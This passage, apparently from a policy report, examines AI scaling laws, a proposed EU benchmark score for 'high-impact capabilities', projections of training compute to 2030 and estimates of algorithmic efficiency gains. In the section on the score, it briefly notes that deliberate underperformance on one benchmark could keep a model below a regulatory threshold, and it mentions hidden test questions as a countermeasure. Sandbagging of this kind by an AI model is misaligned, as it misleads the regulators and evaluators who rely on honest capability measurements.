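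*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, estimates how high a model could score if its developer did good post-training, which is closer to what a regulator would ask. The team used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models with a given pre-training compute should fall below. For 10^24 FLOP, the boundaries were 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

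Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the boundaries stayed in place as new models appeared. They divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted each boundary to the models from one period, and checked it against those from the next. If a boundary were still correct, 2% of the newer models would exceed it. On four benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. On MATH, too many newer models exceeded the boundary at first, which means developers were getting more mathematical ability from the same compute. The same happened to a lesser extent on an instruction-following benchmark.

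This evidence for the link between compute and scores is useful but limited. The researchers checked each boundary only at amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they tested whether the relation lasts over time but not whether it extends to larger models. Taking compute into account also improved the boundaries less than one might expect. The average calibration error, or how far the share of models below the boundary was from 98%, was 2.2% with an S-shaped curve and 3.6% with a flat line that ignored compute. The main tests also used open-weight models, whose developers may work differently from the leading closed laboratories.

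The study also compared models before and after post-training. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Pre-training compute was therefore a better guide to the score a model could reach than to its score before post-training. An evaluator who tests a model before post-training could badly underestimate the finished model on some tasks and get others almost right.

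### Measuring capability across families of models

Scaling laws usually describe a single family of models, which one developer has trained in the same way at several sizes. Ruan and colleagues wanted to compare families without training any models. They gathered the results of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They called the resulting relations observational scaling laws because the data came from existing models.

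Ruan and colleagues' method relies on the fact that a model that is good at one benchmark is usually good at the others, so a single number can capture most of the differences between models. To calculate it, they used principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique which finds the weighted sum of scores that best separates the models. This sum, the first component, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three components together accounted for about 97%. The first was roughly a measure of general capability, and the other two reflected reasoning and programming.

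The researchers then compared this measure with training compute. Within a family, it followed a straight line when they plotted compute on a scale of powers of ten:

capability = θ × log(training compute) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between model families. A family with good training data might reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute that another family needs, so training compute alone is not enough to rank models from different developers. To compare models across families, Ruan and colleagues estimated how much compute Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to match each one.

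The researchers used an S-shaped curve to predict performance on a new task from the capability measures, fitting it to weaker models and testing it on stronger ones. On two benchmarks in which models act over many steps, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from much weaker models. They published further predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The results were close to the predictions.

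The forecasts of GPT-4's performance required its scores on simpler tests. An evaluator could use such forecasts to judge which difficult abilities to expect from a finished model, but not to predict what a planned model would do. That would require knowing θ and ν for the developer's current methods, and a leading company may not publish enough to estimate them.

### The JRC's capability score

The JRC's external experts turned this approach into a score that European officials could calculate. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests measuring these capabilities with a weighted sum of benchmark scores.

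Their example uses 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten possible answers, and GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The calculation works as follows:

1. For each benchmark, subtract the average score from every model's score and divide by the spread of the scores. This puts easy and hard tests on the same scale.
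2. Use PCA to find the weighted sum that best separates the models.
3. Convert the weights so that officials can apply them directly to ordinary scores.

The result is:

score = 2.60 P + 3.27 G + 2.30 M + 1.98 H − 5.25

P, G, M and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions, so 70% becomes 0.70. A model with average results scores about zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' results on it were closer together than on the other tests, so each point represents a bigger difference. When the weights are adjusted for spread, the four tests count almost equally.

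Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an illustrative threshold. Its published score is 0.99, although the rounded weights in the formula give 0.98. An invented model, Birch, shows how the calculation works:

| Benchmark | Birch's result | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 2.60 | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.50 | 3.27 | 1.64 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | 0.85 | 1.98 | 1.68 |

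The contributions add up to 6.52, and subtracting 5.25 gives Birch a score of 1.27, above GPT-4o's. If Birch got only 0.70 on HumanEval, its score would be 0.97, just below the threshold. A developer could therefore avoid the threshold by making its model perform badly on one test. The study argues that low scores would hurt a developer's reputation, and suggests hidden test questions as a check. If the regulator got much better results with the method the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's figure would replace the developer's.

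The formula does not include training compute. The earlier finding that capability rises with compute within a model family connects compute to the score. The score measures the result of training instead of predicting it. Hobbhahn and colleagues see this as an advantage because benchmark results, unlike a count of operations, reflect the quality of the training data. The disadvantage is that a regulator has to wait until there is a model it can test.

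The study also offers a simpler version, a plain average of the four results. Birch averages 0.66 and GPT-4o averages 0.64, so their order stays the same. This version would be easier to explain to the public, and the study suggests it would lose little accuracy.

### How stable the score is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by changing its inputs and comparing the new ranking of models with the original. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

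| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of 2.5 points in every result | 0.97 |
| Random errors of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

A tau of 0.91 means that about 96% of the pairs of models stayed in the same order, which supports the study's claim that the ranking is fairly robust. But a regulator with a threshold needs to know whether a model is above or below it, and that can change even when few models change order. With the published weights, independent errors of 2.5 points in each result would typically move a score by 0.13. Mistral Large scored 0.94, only 0.05 below GPT-4o, so ordinary measurement error could have put either model ahead.

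The example data also have serious faults, which the study acknowledges. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. The scores for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, are hard to believe. It has 73% on MATH-level-5, far above GPT-4o's 48%, but only 8% on MMLU-Pro. Failed test runs create large differences between models, so they may have affected the weights as well as the ranking. The published formula is best treated as a demonstration, and an authority would need clean results before using it.

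The first component explains 69% of the variation in this table, compared with nearly 80% in the work the study builds on. Two models with the same score can therefore have quite different strengths. According to the study, nobody has fully shown what the components mean, and they can change with the choice of models and tests. A score built from general benchmarks would also be a poor measure of ability in a narrow field such as biology. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not claim that their method is suitable for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and they recommend that policy allow for a better one.

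To limit costs, they propose testing in stages. The percentages are illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% does not count as having high-impact capabilities and needs no further tests.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The limits are 40% and 45%, though the wording leaves it unclear whether failing one of them is enough to rule a model out.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the full score.

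In the study's table, the MMLU-Pro limit would rule out 19 of the 33 models, none of which scored as high as GPT-4o. One of them is DeepSeek-R1, which got 50% because of the fault in its test. Early stages save money, but they let one bad test run end the assessment of a strong model.

### When the benchmarks become too easy

In the study, a benchmark is saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the highest possible result. According to the study, HumanEval had probably reached that point by May 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini, the highest-scoring model in the table, scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5, so most of its remaining room for improvement was on the other two tests.

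The formula's maximum score is 4.90, for a model that gets everything right on all four benchmarks, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11. Raising every result from 95% to 99% would add only 0.41, however much more capable the model had become at harder work. The straight-line relation with training compute must also fail near the maximum, because the score can't keep rising as developers add compute.

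Saturation would stop officials from using the formula to identify the most advanced models, as the legal definition requires, though the formula could still identify models better than GPT-4o. By July 2025, according to the study, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. If the best models all scored close to 4.90, officials who raised the threshold would have to separate them by a few questions, some of which may have wrong answers in the official key.

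Recalculating the weights doesn't solve this. If officials used only recent models that all did well, the spread of results would be small. Dividing by a small spread produces large weights, so the score would magnify chance differences of one or two questions. If officials kept older models, the weights would stay moderate but mostly reflect the difference between old and new models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend replacing saturated benchmarks and reviewing the thresholds every six months. They also want the full set to include selected tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software, and MLE-bench, which tests them on machine-learning work. These tasks require a model to use tools over many steps, so the results depend more on how the evaluator sets up the test. The four-benchmark formula has no weights for these tasks, so an authority would have to recalculate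 the whole formula to include them.

Each new set of tests would also produce a new scale, so a score of 1.5 on one set would not mean the same as 1.5 on the next. Officials would have to run some models on both sets before they could say how much capability had grown. CAISI's item response score, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together, is one way to connect results from different tests. For the JRC's method, the practical solution is to keep older models available and retest them whenever the benchmarks change.

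## What official reports say about scaling, and what they assume

The scaling studies describe models that developers have already trained, but governments also want to know what more compute will bring over the next few years. The International AI Safety Report, which countries agreed to support at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, addresses this question. It still states that more training compute produces better models, but it now attributes less of the recent progress to compute than it once did.

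### From larger models to better training

The first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024. Its 75 experts estimated that training compute was growing fourfold a year, training data 2.5-fold and efficiency 1.5- to 3-fold. On those trends, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much compute as those of 2023. Outsiders can't yet check this forecast because there are so few public estimates for 2026 models. The experts also warned that users and researchers often discover only after a model's release how to get better results from it. A model's abilities would therefore remain uncertain even if the compute forecast were correct.

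The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, wrote in the foreword that new models had become markedly better at tests of programming and scientific reasoning.

By October 2025 the explanation for such gains had changed. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first of two short updates, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) credited recent progress mainly to reinforcement learning and extra compute at the time of use, whereas larger models had driven earlier progress. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in more than 100 subjects, had risen from under 5% to about 26% in about a year and a half. The 50% time horizon on software and reasoning tasks had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year.

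Bengio and colleagues added that pre-training was still important, and that the four largest training runs to date had all produced models published in 2025. Reinforcement learning also counts toward training compute. The update therefore shows that the size of the pre-trained model explains less of recent progress than it used to. It doesn't show the same for total training compute, because it doesn't divide the gains between the two.

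Three of the report's leaders, Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, drew a stronger conclusion in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They argued that the improvements had largely come without larger training runs, so developers probably had more clever techniques to find, and further progress was more likely than a plateau. This is reasonable, but the success of one technique is weak evidence that developers will find another.

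Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, interprets the same events differently. It argues that reinforcement learning for reasoning worked only once models had become large enough, and that it works better with more compute. If this is right, the new methods depended on earlier scaling and gave developers another use for compute. The study acknowledges that the episode also shows how hard it is to predict a breakthrough from existing results.

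The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, says that improvements increasingly come from post-training and compute at the time of use, but that more compute in initial training also continues to help. It describes scaling laws as regularities that could break down beyond the range researchers have observed. One of its examples is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved about as much as scaling laws predicted. GPT-5 then did better on several benchmarks, probably with less training compute.

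The second update from 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), covered safeguards and risk management. There seems to have been no further update in 2026. The Australian government's page on the second update (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025) still listed it as the second of two when officials revised the page in June 2026.

A separate United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs, released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months and that shortages of energy and good data could slow growth, according to Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026). Five months earlier, the International AI Safety Report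 had put the doubling time at about seven months.

### How much compute by 2030?

The 2026 report gives two different figures for how much training compute could grow by 2030. Its key points include forecasts that compute for the largest models could grow 125-fold. According to the main text, it has been growing about fivefold a year, which would lead to roughly 3,000 times as much compute by 2030 if the trend continued.

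Both numbers come from fivefold annual growth, which gives a 125-fold increase after three years and a 3,125-fold increase after five. The key points may count from a later starting date, but the report doesn't explain the difference. A technical supplement gives a third figure, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute from GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, to models in 2030. Epoch AI projects a thousandfold increase from 2025 to 2030.

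Converting these projections to yearly growth makes them easier to compare:

| Projection | Increase in training compute | Assumed period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 40 to 100 times | 3 years | 3.4 to 4.6 times |
| 2026 report, key points | 125 times | 5 years | 2.6 times |
| 2026 report, main text | 3,000 times | 5 years | 5.0 times |
| 2026 report, supplement | 10,000 times | 7 years | 3.7 times |
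| Epoch AI | 1,000 times | 5 years | 4.0 times |

Apart from the 125-fold figure, the projections all imply growth of about 3.5 to 5 times a year. Small differences in the annual rate compound. If the largest run today used 10^26 FLOP, the largest in 2030 would use 10^29 at fourfold growth and 3 × 10^29 at fivefold growth. The 125-fold figure gives about 10^28, which is what a minister who read only the key points would expect.

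The projections also share a source, Epoch AI, so when the documents agree about compute, they are largely repeating its estimates. The 2026 report takes its chart of training compute from Epoch AI, and one of the report's writers works there. The working paper on AI's future by staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also relies on Epoch AI for most of its growth rates.

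### Data, power, chips and money

All these projections assume that developers can obtain the resources that larger training runs need. The 2026 report estimates that the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that training sets are approaching that limit. But Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, so either the estimate is too low or developers already use text that the report wouldn't count as high-quality. Under the corrected DeepMind formula, a thousandfold increase in compute would require nearly 30 times as many training tokens.

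The report suggests two ways to get more training data. Video could supply at least 100 times as many tokens as high-quality text, though a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. Developers can also use synthetic data, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In fields without such checks, such as strategic planning, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

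In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Two of the biggest planned data centres, OpenAI's Stargate and Meta's site in Louisiana, are much smaller, at 1.2 and just over 2 gigawatts. The researchers expect new American power supplies to support runs of about 10 gigawatts, which would not be enough for a run at the top of their range. They conclude that energy probably won't stop growth this decade, but expect it to start limiting growth around 2030.

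Chips may be a tighter limit than the official reports suggest. According to Epoch AI, the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips is growing 2.3-fold a year, and one of the largest training runs uses about 2.5% of it. At that rate, capacity would grow 64-fold in five years. A run that used 1,000 times as much compute and lasted as long as today's runs would then need about 39% of the world's capacity, and one that used 3,000 times as much would need about 117%.

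The 2026 report cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. A thousandfold increase would therefore require every chip owned by a company at the top of that range. Longer training runs would ease the problem, and a faster increase in chip production might too. But this simple calculation makes fivefold growth until 2030 look considerably harder than fourfold growth.

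Money is the least certain of the four. The compute for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Hobbs and colleagues report that this cost rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. At that rate, $500 million would become $86 billion after five years. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster of chips would cost about $200 billion, but it expects individual models to cost billions because a developer can spread the price of the chips over several years and uses.

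So far, investment has kept pace. The OECD paper cites a projection that the five biggest American spenders would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 together. Tom's Hardware later reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) that four companies planned to spend almost that much in 2026 alone. Much of this money will pay for serving customers and running experiments, so spending can rise faster than the size of training runs.

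### How the OECD built its scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for AI by 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and used standard foresight methods, such as mapping what drives a trend and scanning for possible surprises. The OECD's expert group on AI futures then reviewed the drafts. The paper uses information up to October 2025 and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

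To make the scenarios concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extended trends in AI's 50% time horizon on several kinds of task. The measurements came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Each scenario has a different rule for how the trend changes:

| Scenario | Rule | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Computer-use tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Length doubles once, then stays there | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
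| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 hours |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Over a month |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over a month |

Small changes to the doubling time greatly change the projected task length. If models could do two-hour software tasks 58 months before mid-2030, and task length was doubling every seven months, a constant rate would give about 8.3 more doublings and a length of about 630 hours. If each doubling took 30% longer than the last, there would be only 4.8 doublings and the length would reach about 54 hours. These results roughly match the published figures if the OECD counts a day as 24 hours, in which case its 24 days would be about 72 eight-hour working days.

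Under the acceleration rule, the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, so task length would become infinite within 70 months. By mid-2030 it would already be about 25 years of continuous work, which is not clear from the table's "over a month". The rule is best treated as a way to illustrate faster progress over a short period.

None of these rules includes training compute. Hobbs and colleagues discuss compute as a cause of progress. In the "stalls" scenario, for example, developers may run into limits on compute and data. But the scenarios' numbers come entirely from the dates when models reached certain task lengths, so a reader can't use them to work out what would happen if compute grew half as fast.

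Hobbs and colleagues gave the scenarios no probabilities. The experts' expectations for 2030 mostly matched "slows" or "continues", though all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The 2026 report includes the same four scenarios, but it isn't independent support for them, because its writers collaborated with the OECD on them and seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed were Bengio and six of his senior advisers.

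The OECD's "stalls" scenario, which had software tasks at four hours in 2030, already looks dated. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, although it considers values above 16 hours unreliable. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

### The argument for extrapolating

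Epoch AI makes the fullest case that compute can be used to forecast AI. Its researchers assume that recent trends will continue unless there is a clear reason why they won't. They looked for such a reason in investment, data, hardware and energy, and found none strong enough to stop growth before 2030. They also argue that once scores on a task begin to rise with scale, further increases usually follow. They therefore expect models to solve many of today's hard benchmarks by 2030.

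Epoch AI also answers two objections. The first is that better algorithms, not compute, drive progress. Epoch AI replies that the most important algorithms were those that let developers make good use of more compute, and that researchers need compute to discover them. The second is that data will run out. Epoch AI expects public text and other media to last a few more years, after which developers can increasingly use compute to generate training data.

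The reply about algorithms is the weaker of the two. If a new method lets a developer do more with the same chips, capability can rise faster than a compute forecast implies, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a key uncertainty. Its researchers also don't claim to know when AI will match people at every mental task. Scores on some benchmarks don't yet improve with scale, so there is no trend to extend, and the tasks AI finds hardest may be missing from existing benchmarks.

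### The sceptical case

Some experts Hobbs and colleagues cite think that models mostly memorise their training data and fill in the gaps between examples. On this view, a model's vast knowledge hides weak reasoning, and adding compute will eventually stop being worth the cost. Other research suggests that models do form abstract concepts and combine them in new ways, so the question is unresolved.

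Bengio and colleagues report evidence that supports the sceptics. In one study, reasoning models failed on problems above a certain level of complexity, even when they had enough compute. In another, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. These results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and they don't show that larger or better-trained models will have the same weaknesses.

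Reasoning training might also give a large gain only once. It began with a small share of developers' compute, so developers could increase that share quickly. Hobbs and colleagues include an estimate that this growth would probably slow by 2026, as reasoning training approached the total compute available for training. They add that gains from reasoning training seem to spread to other subjects less readily than gains from pre-training.

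Their own arguments support a slowdown better than a complete stall. They note that even disappointing returns from compute would bring some improvement, and that past experience suggests researchers will find at least some better methods by 2030. A sceptic need only claim that each new dollar spent on compute will improve capability less than the last. In DeepMind's formula, loss already falls by less with each equal addition of compute.

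### Which assumptions have support

The International AI Safety Report, the OECD paper and Epoch AI's study all have to take a position on the same few assumptions, but they defend them to different degrees:

| Assumption | Support in the three documents |
|---|---|
| Developers can keep increasing training compute until 2030 | Detailed arguments about power, chips and data |
| Investors will keep paying for it | Past spending and announced plans |
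| More compute will keep improving models | Past results, with warnings that the pattern may end |
| Reasoning gains will spread beyond mathematics and programming | Little evidence, and experts disagree |
| Better scores will mean more useful work | Some evidence from software and biology, with conflicting results |
| Task length will keep doubling at a steady rate | Past measurements only |

The assumptions about investment and improvement depend on each other. Epoch AI predicts that better models will be valuable enough to justify spending on the compute that improves them. If returns disappointed investors, spending would fall and compute would grow more slowly, as the 2026 report also warns. If each assumption has an 80% chance of holding, and one is likely to fail whenever the other does, the chance that both hold is closer to 80% than to the 64% expected if they were independent. But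 a failure would do more damage, because it would probably involve both.

Recent results suggest that AI will keep improving, at least on benchmarks. The 2026 report cites a survey in which experts gave even odds that AI would reach 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026. The experts were far too cautious about mathematics. But the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from training compute, or whether fields without checkable answers will improve as quickly.

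The evidence that higher benchmark scores lead to more useful work is weaker. Epoch AI points to evidence that benchmark results and practical progress have risen together in software and biology. The 2026 report, however, calls the relationship poorly understood and notes that the software tasks behind the time-horizon trend don't involve incomplete information or shared work, as real projects do. The OECD paper describes randomised trials with conflicting results. In one, AI assistants made programmers 26% faster at completing tasks. In another, they made experienced developers working in their own areas of expertise about 20% slower.

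The steady doubling of task length is the least explained trend. The 2026 report projects that if task length keeps doubling every seven months, AI will be able to complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, with an 80% success rate. It gives this projection alongside those for training compute, but doesn't calculate one from the other. Training compute, data and the compute used on each task all grew while the trend was forming, and algorithms improved, so the trend alone can't show how much progress would slow if only one of them slowed.

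## Why the same training compute buys more capability over time

Developers keep improving their training methods and data, so they need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of capability. Researchers usually call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency, though better data may account for much of it. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about threefold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

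### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the number of operations with how well a developer uses them:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency factor

The efficiency factor is how many times as much compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with a reference year's methods. If a 2026 model took 10^25 FLOP and its developer's methods are 27 times as efficient as those of 2023, its effective compute is 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms.

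*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The paper multiplies a 1.5-fold improvement in hardware for the same money, a 2.5-fold increase in spending and a threefold gain in efficiency to get 11.25, which it rounds down to ten.

By the same arithmetic, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls quickly. Suppose a capability needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023. After three years, it would need 27 times less (about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP) with threefold annual gains, or 216 times less (about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP) with sixfold annual gains. A cluster of 10,000 chips that took 23 days for the original run would then take about 21 hours in the slower case and under three hours in the faster one. A legal threshold would have to fall just as quickly to keep covering the same capability, a problem that *The Closing Window* (2026) raises.

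### How researchers estimate the gain

Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they usually attribute to it whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure technological progress, as the growth that labour and capital don't explain. With this method, an error in estimating how much compute helps also makes the efficiency estimate wrong.

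Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from DeepMind's formula for loss and let each parameter and each token become more valuable every year:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since the reference year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the effective parameters and the effective data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, which people usually round to three. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) had found a similar halving time of about nine months for image recognition.

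The 2024 study covers only pre-training, and loss is a poor guide to particular skills. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this formula, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. They then calculated b for the leading models, where it rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the yearly gain is e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold.

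The result depends heavily on k, and only three model families, all from Meta, had enough data. Llama and Llama 2 gave gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gave a 20-fold gain because its k was only 0.12. A lower k means compute helps less, so more of the progress must come from better methods. The full range was 1 to 50 times a year, so the sixfold figure is only a rough central estimate.

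The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once a model has reached it. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average that used his own weights.

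One of Scher's checks compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, even though the newer model used about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 40-fold a year.

Two other estimates are closer to the middle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 3.2-fold annual gain, based on the falling price of using open-weight models with the same GPQA-diamond score, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a personal best guess of tenfold, including post-training.

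| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | FLOP needed in 2026 for what took 10^25 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 2 to 6 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Scher, median | 16 times | 2 to 200 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
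| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | 2 to 200 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Scher's range applies to his 20-fold forecast for the following year. The table's last figure, 4.6 × 10^19 operations, is hard to believe. A single chip performing 5 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 26 hours, and it seems very unlikely that anyone could train a model to match a leading 2023 one that way. A 60-fold rate may describe some capabilities for a year or two, but it shouldn't be extended much further.

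### Why the estimates differ

Matching an existing model is easier than advancing the frontier, because the developer knows that the target is reachable, can copy published methods and may be able to train on the existing model's answers. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects that new capabilities will probably be widely available within a year of first appearing in a model. The catch-up rate is the right one for judging how soon smaller developers will have those capabilities, but it would overstate what the leading developer can expect from its next training run.

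The gain at the frontier is also harder to measure, because nobody has trained a model using 2023 methods and 2026 amounts of compute. Researchers have to estimate how such a model would perform by extrapolating from smaller ones.

The studies also include different kinds of progress. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study leaves out post-training, and their 2025 study leaves out models known to have learned from a larger one. Scher includes both. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-authored the 2025 study, pointed out in a reply that Scher's estimate may also be too high because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

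Shah's larger worry was that the method gives unstable results. Even among models with the most reliable compute figures, the lines showed gains ranging from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. Errors in individual estimates can have a large effect, because the method selects whichever model seems to have used the least compute. Results can also be distorted if the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed. Grok-3 was the first to reach one of Scher's scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. That difference is too large to reflect a week of improvement in AI methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold.

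The two researchers made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later someone would match its score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Shah also agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

The lower estimates also have problems. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. But the developers with the best methods may also have the most chips, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more chips. According to Epoch AI, correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

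### Some methods save more at larger scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without important innovations. Most of the innovations each saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

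The exception was the transformer, the network design that almost all language models have used since its introduction in 2017. In a comparison with the LSTM, an older design, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the amounts of compute that developers were using in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain, and DeepMind's better balance between parameters and data for another 3.7-fold. The two changes made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore come from the growing benefit of these two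 earlier changes.

If they are right, the worked example above is too optimistic about small training runs. It applies a gain that researchers measured mostly on large runs to runs 27 or 216 times smaller, where the same methods may save less compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain since 2012 is only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better methods help only while a developer has enough compute to exploit them, so capability eventually stops rising if compute stops growing. In that case, multiplying separate growth rates, as *From AGI to ASI* does, would give a misleading forecast for a period when chips were scarce. Researchers at the University of Chicago found, in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop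 and test.

The evidence for this is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated to about 100,000 times more compute. The experiments also didn't test better data or reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks that data quality probably explains much of the recent progress, since capability rose for a year without much growth in training compute.

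### How post-training adds capability

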